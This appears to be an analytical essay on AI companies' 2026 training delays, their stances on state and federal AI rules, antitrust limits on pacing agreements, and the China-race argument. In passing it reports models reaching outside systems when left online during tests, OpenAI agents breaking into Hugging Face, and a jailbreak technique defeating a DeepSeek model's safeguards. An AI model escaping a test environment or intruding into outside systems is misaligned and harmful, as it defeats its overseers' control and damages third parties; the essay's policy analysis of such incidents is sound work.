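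Several delays also followed accidents, which makes it harder to know what a company would have done otherwise. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could not have carried on as before without risking more breaches, angry customers or government intervention. Compared with those outcomes, the August pause may have saved it money.

Even Anthropic's delay came after trouble with its own models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* describes four models that reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Amodei's statement that no incident caused the delay may still be right, because the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft, and these incidents involved models escaping from a test.

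Protecting weights is also partly self-interested, since even a purely commercial company might accept a six-week delay to keep a thief from wiping out its lead. Part of the delay would then pass the consistency test, but outsiders could learn little from it about what Anthropic would give up for safety alone. Alignment work is better evidence of that. It has commercial value too, since customers dislike models that ignore instructions, but skipping it doesn't help a thief.

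The biggest difficulty in judging what the delays cost is that the companies slowed down at about the same time. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post about the delay, Roger Dearnaley estimated that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic planned to slow itself. If so, both companies lose about six weeks and the gap between them hardly changes. Anthropic's delay would then be closer to a delay under a common rule than to one company stopping alone.

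The order of events is relevant to the removal test. OpenAI stopped much of its training in late September, and Anthropic wrote in its prospectus on 26 October that it had recently decided to delay pretraining. If competition had really been keeping Anthropic from delaying, we would expect it to delay once a rival paused. But Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of safety and does not mention OpenAI's pause. Anthropic may have decided before it knew about the pause, or it might have made the same decision anyway.

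The companies' own estimates do not settle how much the delays cost, because nearly everyone who gives one has a reason to make the cost sound large. A company that wants to avoid a safety measure will emphasise its cost, and so will a company that wants credit for adopting one. Amodei was defending Anthropic against an accusation of greed when he described what it had lost on Mythos. Lawyers who write a prospectus also have a reason to emphasise the cost, because investors are more likely to sue over a risk the company omitted than over one that never materialised.

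Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as Yeni Şafak reports, that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. The warning is among 93 pages of risks in a 335-page document, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly list a great many risks. The warning is therefore evidence that precautions could slow Anthropic down, not that they have. thezvi thinks the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If so, its emphasis differs from that of Amodei's answer to Calvin a few days earlier.

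The evidence is still enough to reject the claim that no company can ever wait. Anthropic withheld a leading model for months and grew very quickly, and OpenAI interrupted its training in August without an obvious loss that quarter. None of the delays of 2026 tested whether a company could stop training for six months while its rivals continued.

### Whether caution helped to sell shares

Tech Trenches criticises Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original November date, so nobody can confirm that Anthropic moved it. It adds that Anthropic seems to issue warnings about AI close to product launches and financing events. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November and publicised the delay eleven days later. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) raised a similar suspicion about commercial motives in September.

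The timing of Amodei's essays is weak evidence that they were planned around Anthropic's commercial events, because there were so many of those events. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, published its prospectus on 26 October, released two more models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from his first essay on 12 September to his second on 30 November, 69 fell within eleven days of at least one of those events. An essay published on a random day in that period would probably have looked suspicious too. Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the dates.

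Amodei's second essay also came too late to help sell the shares in the original offering, although a higher share price still benefits employees and founders who kept their shares. Lawmakers were also an audience. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the delay would end at about the time a new Congress took office, and Anthropic was asking that Congress for legislation.

It is unclear from the share price whether investors liked the delay. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, at $106.45. But funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, because MSCI was adding them to the indexes at the close. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped this up. Shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell during the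 day, so some investors were evidently reacting to that passage.

Investors may already have known about the delay when Amodei announced it in November. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches infers that this was the same delay, which is reasonable because the purpose and approximate length match, although Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. If the inference is right, investors had known about the delay for five weeks, and the price on 30 November is weak evidence of what they thought it would cost.

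A prospectus is better evidence than an essay that the delay was real, because a company can be sued for making false statements in a prospectus. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. Jacob Young, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, expected that an employee would speak up if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Both arguments are better support for the claim that a delay happened than for the claim that it mattered. A company can truthfully report a delay even if the plan would have slipped anyway, and an employee might not notice that a schedule was unrealistic from the beginning.

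Waiting for hardware could have caused such a slip. Anthropic rents computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX and told investors that it expected to have all of that capacity by December 2026. A training run that starts in January may therefore have more chips available than one that starts in November. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, or that Anthropic meant to use those chips for the new model, but an outsider trying to measure what Anthropic gave up by delaying would need to rule out hardware as a cause.

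### A record that outsiders could check

To make a delay checkable, a company would have to record its plan before deciding to wait. The plan should give the starting date, the number of chips reserved and anything else that must be ready. An outside reviewer could keep a confidential copy. If the company later announced a six-week delay, the reviewer could confirm the original starting date and check that the chips would have been available.

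The reviewer would also need to see how the company used its chips during the delay. If a company had reserved 100,000 chips and used 90,000 to improve a product it was about to release, it would have postponed one kind of capability work to do another. The sacrifice would be much clearer if it had used most of them for security and alignment experiments, or left them idle. For the 14-day wait, the reviewer would need a log of every job that used the new model, including each job's purpose. Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't say whether anyone keeps such a log, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

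Anthropic should also write down what would end the delay. It should list particular defences and tests, because "better security" is too vague for anyone to check in January whether the company has finished the work or lost patience. It would help to include estimates, made before the delay begins, of the lead and the expected loss of revenue. Comparing them with the results a year later would give companies and critics a better idea of how delays affect both.

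The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could act as witnesses to a delay. According to thezvi, neither company has fully delivered the access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that includes the filing of the prospectus and probably the decision to delay. They were measuring how much AI was speeding up research, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence they found most informative. If they had also been asked to record the planned date of the next training run, the delay would have had an outside witness.

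## How AI companies respond to rules that would bind their rivals too

None of the delays of 2026 showed how long OpenAI or Anthropic could hold back while the other carried on. A law that bound both would mean neither had to hold back alone, so a company whose domestic rivals really constrain it has a reason to want one. Legislators have proposed several such laws since 2024, and the companies have had to decide whether to support them.

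A state law can also be a common rule, because every developer that does business in California has to follow Californian law, wherever its offices are. Companies often complain about a patchwork of state laws, which does cost more to follow than a single law. But every developer that sells nationwide faces the same patchwork, so it puts them at a competitive disadvantage only against foreign rivals that sell nothing in the United States.

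### Two California bills

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, opposed the bill.

OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set safety rules for frontier models. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so companies couldn't escape it by moving. Preferring federal rules is reasonable, but no amendment to a state bill could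 have satisfied that preference.

In July, Anthropic asked Wiener for changes that he could make to the bill, including removing the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. He made many of them, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic therefore does well on the common-rule test, although the changes also weakened the rule. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

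SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is much narrower. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had already signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. That request could reflect a wish to avoid duplicate paperwork, and is neither clear support for the bill nor clear opposition to it.

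In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315. He describes all three as transparency laws, which he considered the right approach while the risks were still unclear. But Anthropic was already publishing its safety policy and test results, so these laws mostly required its rivals to do the same. Such laws also don't guarantee that the public sees how a company really makes decisions. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. Anthropic could therefore pass the test by supporting these laws while changing little about what it did.

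### The campaign against state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and offer developers a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. It argued that state laws would burden American companies and so help Chinese ones. Google also asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate removed from the bill by 99 votes to 1 in July. Amodei says he "publicly fought against" the ban. It included no federal safety rules to replace the states' rules, so American developers would have been as free to undercut one another on safety as before. A company worried only about domestic rivals had nothing to gain from it. Either fear of China or dislike of regulation could explain support for the ban.

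In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million. The committee says it wants one national framework for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than the company's letters are.

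Andreessen Horowitz does not train frontier models, so it cannot say that a rival forces it to cut safety tests. It can object that rules written for large companies will crush the start-ups it invests in. That is a coherent objection to some laws, but it fits SB 53 poorly because that law reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

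Bores accuses technology companies of supporting rules in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to oppose them. Axios reported in September 2026 that he cites as an example OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it is working on safeguards governments don't yet require, which does not address the accusation. Bores has a reason to be angry with OpenAI's president, and the Massachusetts proposal may have had faults. But if Bores is right, OpenAI was resisting a rule that would have covered its domestic rivals too.

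OpenAI had already published its own plan for federal rules in June. The plan included evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests frontier models. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the plan reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. For example, developers could hardly file comparable reports before someone had decided what to compare. A company could therefore sincerely support such a plan years before having to comply with it.

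### What senators heard about foreign rivals

Companies made some of these arguments to Congress well before the campaign against state laws. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. People from the technology industry were the largest group of witnesses, though Leach gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

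Leach found that industry witnesses often said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values and interests. Senators took up all three ideas. Leach calls the third AI nationalism. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, told senators to balance security concerns against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted to promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

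Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation. His warning is almost the reverse of the usual argument from competition. If Chinese developers face heavy regulation at home, it is harder to argue that American developers need to be free of rules to keep up.

Leach also sees a contradiction between calling AI inevitable and calling it so fragile that strict rules would stop it. Both claims can be true if strict American rules would merely move the work abroad. But then the witnesses needed to show that it would move, and the quoted passages contain no estimate of the American lead or of how much any rule would reduce it. The study is good evidence that appeals to national rivalry were part of the debate, but its method cannot show whether the witnesses believed these appeals or whether the appeals changed any senator's mind.

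At the first of these hearings, in May 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later, according to the Washington Post, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release such models would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have changed his mind as Chinese models improved, but Congress had also shifted from considering regulation to trying to prevent it.

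### What the companies proposed in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI changed its position again after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported, and on 21 September, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI published competing proposals within hours of each other. They differ most in who would make a company obey:

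| Proposal | What developers would do | Who could make them |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Assess risks before training, internal use and release; undergo tests and audits; admit outside evaluators; wait before using a much more capable model to build the next; meet safety standards that rise with capability | A public authority that could block training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Show that safeguards are adequate before a model passes each agreed level of capability | Left open |
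| White House accord | Adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

Amodei's list would bind Anthropic in ways that its own policy does not. Mynavi News reports that the authority could extend the proposed wait, whereas Anthropic could abandon its own 14-day wait at any time. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also says that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care.

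A company may support a rule mainly for the liability protection that comes with it. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify models and given the developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Amodei's principles include no such protection, which makes them better evidence that he wants the rules themselves.

OpenAI's proposal grew out of an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. He called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much their monitoring of models must improve before they cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In support, OpenAI says that its September pause hurt it competitively, and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable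 standards. Common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind its rivals.

One would expect a constrained company to reason this way, but the measure OpenAI suggests, perplexity, makes the standard hard to enforce. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. But developers divide text into pieces differently, so equally good predictions can have different perplexities. If a model gives a whole sentence a chance of 1 in 4,096, its perplexity is 8 if the sentence is divided into four pieces and 4 if it is divided into six.

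According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki himself accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot check them. It also proposes using other evaluations. But unless somebody independent measures the models, a company could support a threshold and then report that it hasn't reached it.

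Many employees had asked for something similar in July in a letter known as *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to back international efforts to pace AI development. The letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Some signatories knew that pressure in detail. Still, a signature from an employee, or even a chief executive, does not commit the company to support any particular bill.

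Google's position is less clear. Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's call for pacing in September, and Google signed the White House accord later that month, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Amodei says the accord advocates steps like the embedded evaluators he had proposed. But the accord is voluntary, so it can't give a company worried about its rivals the assurance it needs most, that they will comply too. Signing it shows little about whether Google or Meta would accept a law.

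Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has been the most openly opposed to slowing down. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* paraphrases him as arguing in the summer that any policy delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead. But he wanted the government to see new capabilities early so it could protect critical systems. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that after Amodei's September essay, he added that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product.

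A month's delay for every American developer would not change Meta's position relative to OpenAI and Google. Zuckerberg's argument therefore depends entirely on foreign rivals and how far behind they are. That argument is consistent with his opposition to a domestic rule, so he does not fail the common-rule test. His argument about consumers has the same limit as Tsoy's model of safety investment, because customers may not mind a danger to other people.

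### Whether support is a way to burden smaller companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption from antitrust law "sure sounds like moat-digging". On this view, the leading companies want rules because new competitors could not afford to follow them.

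But Amodei's principles apply to companies at or near the frontier, and few small companies can afford to be there. The proposed wait would also hurt the leader most at first, because a follower's weaker model would not have to wait. The suspicion is more plausible for a company that is about to catch up. Suppose a start-up with one good model and six months of money reaches the threshold. A 90-day wait would use up half of its remaining time, while Anthropic could rely on income from its existing products.

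Legislators could test the companies' motives by paying for small developers' audits or by letting those developers use a government tester for free. A company would have reason to object if it wanted the cost of audits to keep out small competitors, but not if it wanted safety.

Amodei published his principles for AI rules just after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress for the session starting in January. Stanton (2026) says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats could pass a bill, but the White House might respond coldly. Amodei's support for regulation was therefore riskier than it would have been in 2025, though a presidential veto could still spare Anthropic from complying. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

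Even if a law passes, it may require little of AI companies. thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that anyone knows how to write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. The companies' real preferences may become clearer when Congress has to define an unacceptable risk and decide who can stop a training run.

### Whether antitrust law prevents an agreement to slow down

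Companies could also try to slow down together without a new law. Amodei wrote in September that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

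Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, which the law firm Holland & Knight wrote for companies considering agreements to slow AI development, explains that courts use two standards. Some agreements, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal whatever the reason for them. For most others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court put an agreement to slow AI development in the first group, a safety argument probably wouldn't make it legal.

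In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that the National Society of Professional Engineers could not defend its ban on price competition among members by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. The society had claimed that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

AI companies would have a better chance under antitrust law if they paid for safety research together but each decided its own timetable. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic because he thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase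 output and so help competition.

Antitrust law can also punish companies for agreeing to be less careful. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the same division, says developers who jointly decided not to adopt safety measures could face charges. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

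Antitrust law allows a developer to delay a model or admit outside evaluators on its own, because neither involves an agreement with competitors. Competitors can also lobby for a law together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four subscribers who sued those companies on 18 September over an alleged pact to slow down do not object to such lobbying. A company therefore can't use antitrust law to explain why it opposed SB 1047 or skipped a test.

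The subscribers argue in their suit that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay within hours. They say that a slower industry would make their subscriptions less valuable. But Amodei was asking for permission to hold talks, which suggests that the companies had not yet reached a deal. Still, the suit shows that the risk of being sued over pacing is real.

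The companies had an easier way to find out what the law allows, because the Justice Department will review a specific plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said in September that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. In 2014 the department and the FTC issued guidance reassuring companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. That guidance is a useful precedent for sharing test methods or reports of escaped agents, but less so for agreeing on release dates or the size of training runs.

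Critics see the request for a broad exemption as a sign of bad faith. Sacks calls it a pretext for building a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though the Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself. Several wanted official guidance instead. In mid-November they were still recommending review letters as a possible help, so apparently no developer had yet tested whether antitrust law was an obstacle by requesting one. A developer whose narrow plan was refused would have much more reason to blame antitrust law.

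A favourable letter from the Justice Department would not remove all the antitrust risk. It would describe only how the department meant to use its own powers, so subscribers and state governments could still sue, though a court might find the letter persuasive. A statute that required every developer to slow down would give much better protection, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of an agreement among themselves. This gives a company that wants to slow down but fears an antitrust suit another reason to support such a statute.

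## China as an argument against AI regulation in the United States

A federal law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not a laboratory in Beijing. American officials who oppose strict AI rules rely on this fact when they argue that competition with China leaves the country no choice, just as a company might argue about its rivals.

### What officials have said

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects this remark and many like it. At the same hearing Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said she wanted to win against China too. The two parties shared that goal and disagreed mainly about whether regulation would hinder it.

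In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's statement that winning is "imperative" for the United States and its allies.

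The argument returned in September 2026, when Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. Treasury Secretary Bessent had just said that America could not pause, adding, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," according to Axios. A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that America was leading China and would continue to, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

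In the remarks that reporters quoted, none of the three men named a Chinese laboratory or estimated how far behind it was, so their claims fail the evidence test. Johnson also grouped moratoriums with audits, but a moratorium stops development, whereas an audit can run alongside it. Even if a moratorium would give China the lead, companies might still need audits.

### The argument written out

The officials rarely state every step, but their argument seems to need four premises:

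1. China is racing for the same goal as the United States.
2. Regulation would slow American companies enough to matter.
3. China will neither slow down nor regulate its own companies.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers that regulation would reduce.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the doctrine behind this argument the Regulation Sacrifice. According to the doctrine, every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a government should win first and regulate later. Abiri tries to show that the doctrine fails even if national security is all that matters.

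Few officials go that far. Bessent, for instance, also said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create. A more careful official could claim only that a particular rule would reduce security overall. Abiri's evidence is much stronger against the sweeping doctrine than against this narrower claim.

### Whether China is racing for the same goal

Chinese leaders' stated goals are the best evidence for the first premise. In 2017 their government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips.

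Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents this ambition as a serious threat. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories close to the frontier. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had access to its hacking abilities first.

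Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues that China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts a Chinese strategy built around long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He also wrote a 2025 paper on the race, titled *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

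On this view, the AI race is largely an American narrative that American companies helped to spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how the companies promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety rules, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

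The story that China is racing to AGI serves the people who tell it, but some Chinese companies do fit it. Alibaba's chief executive has said that AGI is now the company's main objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore more convincing about the Chinese state than about every Chinese laboratory. Rendall and his co-authors, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but fear that an American rush to build it could change that.

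Anthropic's position is closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's than it first appears. Anthropic says the word "race" misleadingly suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. Both could accept that China wants to lead in AI and still disagree about whether it is rushing to build superintelligence. The difference matters for regulation because a government planning for 2030 has less reason to see a six-week American delay as an opportunity. But even without speeding up, China could still catch up if American companies stopped for long enough.

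### Whether regulation slows American companies

Rules can slow companies down. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Small AI companies could suffer in the same way, and an understaffed licensing office could delay companies of all sizes.

He answers that good rules cause little delay and sometimes save time. He points to a review of 58 studies, which he says confirms that environmental rules encourage innovation, and to California's requirement for zero-emission cars, which he credits with helping to create Tesla. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. Firms in it reached the market 40 per cent faster than through the usual approval process. In the United States, the median review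 time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set up fees and deadlines.

The last two examples compare good regulation with worse regulation, so they cannot show that regulation causes no delay. By Amodei's estimate, a review of almost ten months would use up most or all of America's lead. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors called clear regulation the main driver of market growth. He presents it as early evidence about AI rules, but the investors were talking about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

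The best counterexample to Abiri's case is his own example of ERNIE Bot, Baidu's chatbot, which Chinese regulators held back for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment. He mentions the delay to show that Chinese companies face real rules, but it also shows that a rule can cause a delay long enough to matter. Later models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised, which supports his broader claim that how a rule is designed matters more than whether it exists.

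The second premise is therefore true of only some rules. An office that had to approve each model could delay releases for months, while a duty to publish a safety plan would hardly delay them. An official who cites competition with China against both rules ignores this difference in delay.

### Whether China will refuse to slow down or regulate

Sacks was wrong if he meant that China would leave its AI companies alone. Since August 2023, developers of generative AI there have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered. China also requires labels on synthetic media. It has no comprehensive AI law, but the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to Free Press Journal.

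Defenders of the premise can reply that these rules protect the party more than they protect the world from a dangerous model. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it internally. Beijing also softened the rules before adopting them, dropping a general licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri also sees a milder version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing.

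Chinese developers have also published less about safety than American ones. Anthropic, which competes with them, reports that as of 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had released any safety evaluation results. The US government's testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

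At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, responded to calls from Amodei and Altman to slow down. "Development is paramount," he said, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Free Press Journal. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

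Both men accepted some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals, a concern close to Amodei's about AI that builds its successors. Gong compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting. He wanted Washington and Beijing to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. The two men do not decide Chinese policy, but their objections suggest that China might accept some common rules while refusing a general slowdown.

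Distrust of American motives would make even that difficult. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the Global Times in September that no company would really slow down, though OpenAI had paused some of its training a month earlier. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Ma and Bessent each assume that the other's country would take advantage of any restraint.

The two governments have barely tested whether they could cooperate on AI risks. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on those risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. But Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at that month's Apec summit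 in Shenzhen, and by December the status of both the dialogue and the reporting channel was unclear.

Agreeing to talk is only a small step towards passing the common-rule test. According to Abiri, Washington had earlier rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it, while Beijing had warned against any framework that might contain China's progress. China's refusal to slow down unilaterally is weak evidence of what it would do if the United States offered to slow down too and allow inspections.

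### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Bessent's "nothing else matters" makes sense if the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI would dominate all the others, a view Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think a lead of a few months at the right moment could be permanent. They expect AI to take over AI research, so that the leader's better models produce better successors and even a small gap keeps widening. The leader would then use its advantage to build weapons and defences that could easily disarm an opponent, perhaps even one with nuclear missiles.

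Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The fourth premise therefore deserves an answer even from people who think the present race is mostly fictional.

Abiri's first answer is that leads in AI do not last. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3 per cent higher than the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7 per cent, although America had about ten times as much computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Leads shrink because researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and competitors who are behind find cheaper methods. If a lead disappears within months, a government that gives up oversight to gain one accepts a danger that will outlast the benefit.

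Abiri's point is a good answer to anyone who expects today's lead to last by itself, but it does not refute the dominance doctrine. Followers caught up while people still did most of the research, and according to the doctrine, catching up will become harder once AI does it. Anthropic explains the narrow gap differently, saying that Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad and use distillation to copy American models. It thinks closing these routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Abiri's point is also a problem for supporters of regulation, because even a modest delay could erase a short lead.

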